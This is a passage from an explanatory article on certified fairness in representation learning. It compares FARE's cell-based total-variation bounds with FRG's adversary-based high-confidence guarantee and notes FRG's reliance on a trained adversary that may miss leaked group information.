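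Suppose 5,000 examples from each group fall into 10 cells fixed beforehand. A standard bound on observed frequencies, simpler than FARE's own procedure, gives 95 per cent confidence that the true TV exceeds the observed one by at most 0.065. If the observed TV is 0.05, no classifier's rates can differ between the groups by more than 0.115, and no decoder can identify the group with more than 55.8 per cent accuracy on balanced data. With 1,000 cells, the margin grows to 0.53. Finer cells keep more information for other tasks but make the guarantee much weaker. On real datasets, some of FARE's certified limits were lower than the differences that Jovanović and colleagues measured for earlier methods, which offered no certificate.

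*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removes the restriction to cells. Its method, FRG, lets the user choose the tolerance ε and the confidence level. FRG trains an encoder on one part of the data, then separately trains an adversary to predict the group from the encoder's vectors. On the remaining data, it computes an upper confidence limit on the difference between the groups in how often the adversary outputs "yes". It releases the encoder if the limit is at most ε, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found". In experiments on three datasets, each of six competing methods either exceeded the tolerance at least 10 per cent of the time or predicted the task labels less well than FRG.

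FRG ends with an equivalence test, but its guarantee for all classifiers assumes an optimal adversary, which FRG in practice approximates by training one. Jovanović and colleagues had already objected to earlier methods that substituted a trained network for the optimal adversary, because nobody could tell how good the approximation was. If training misses a decoder that can recover the group, FRG can release an encoder whose vectors still reveal it.
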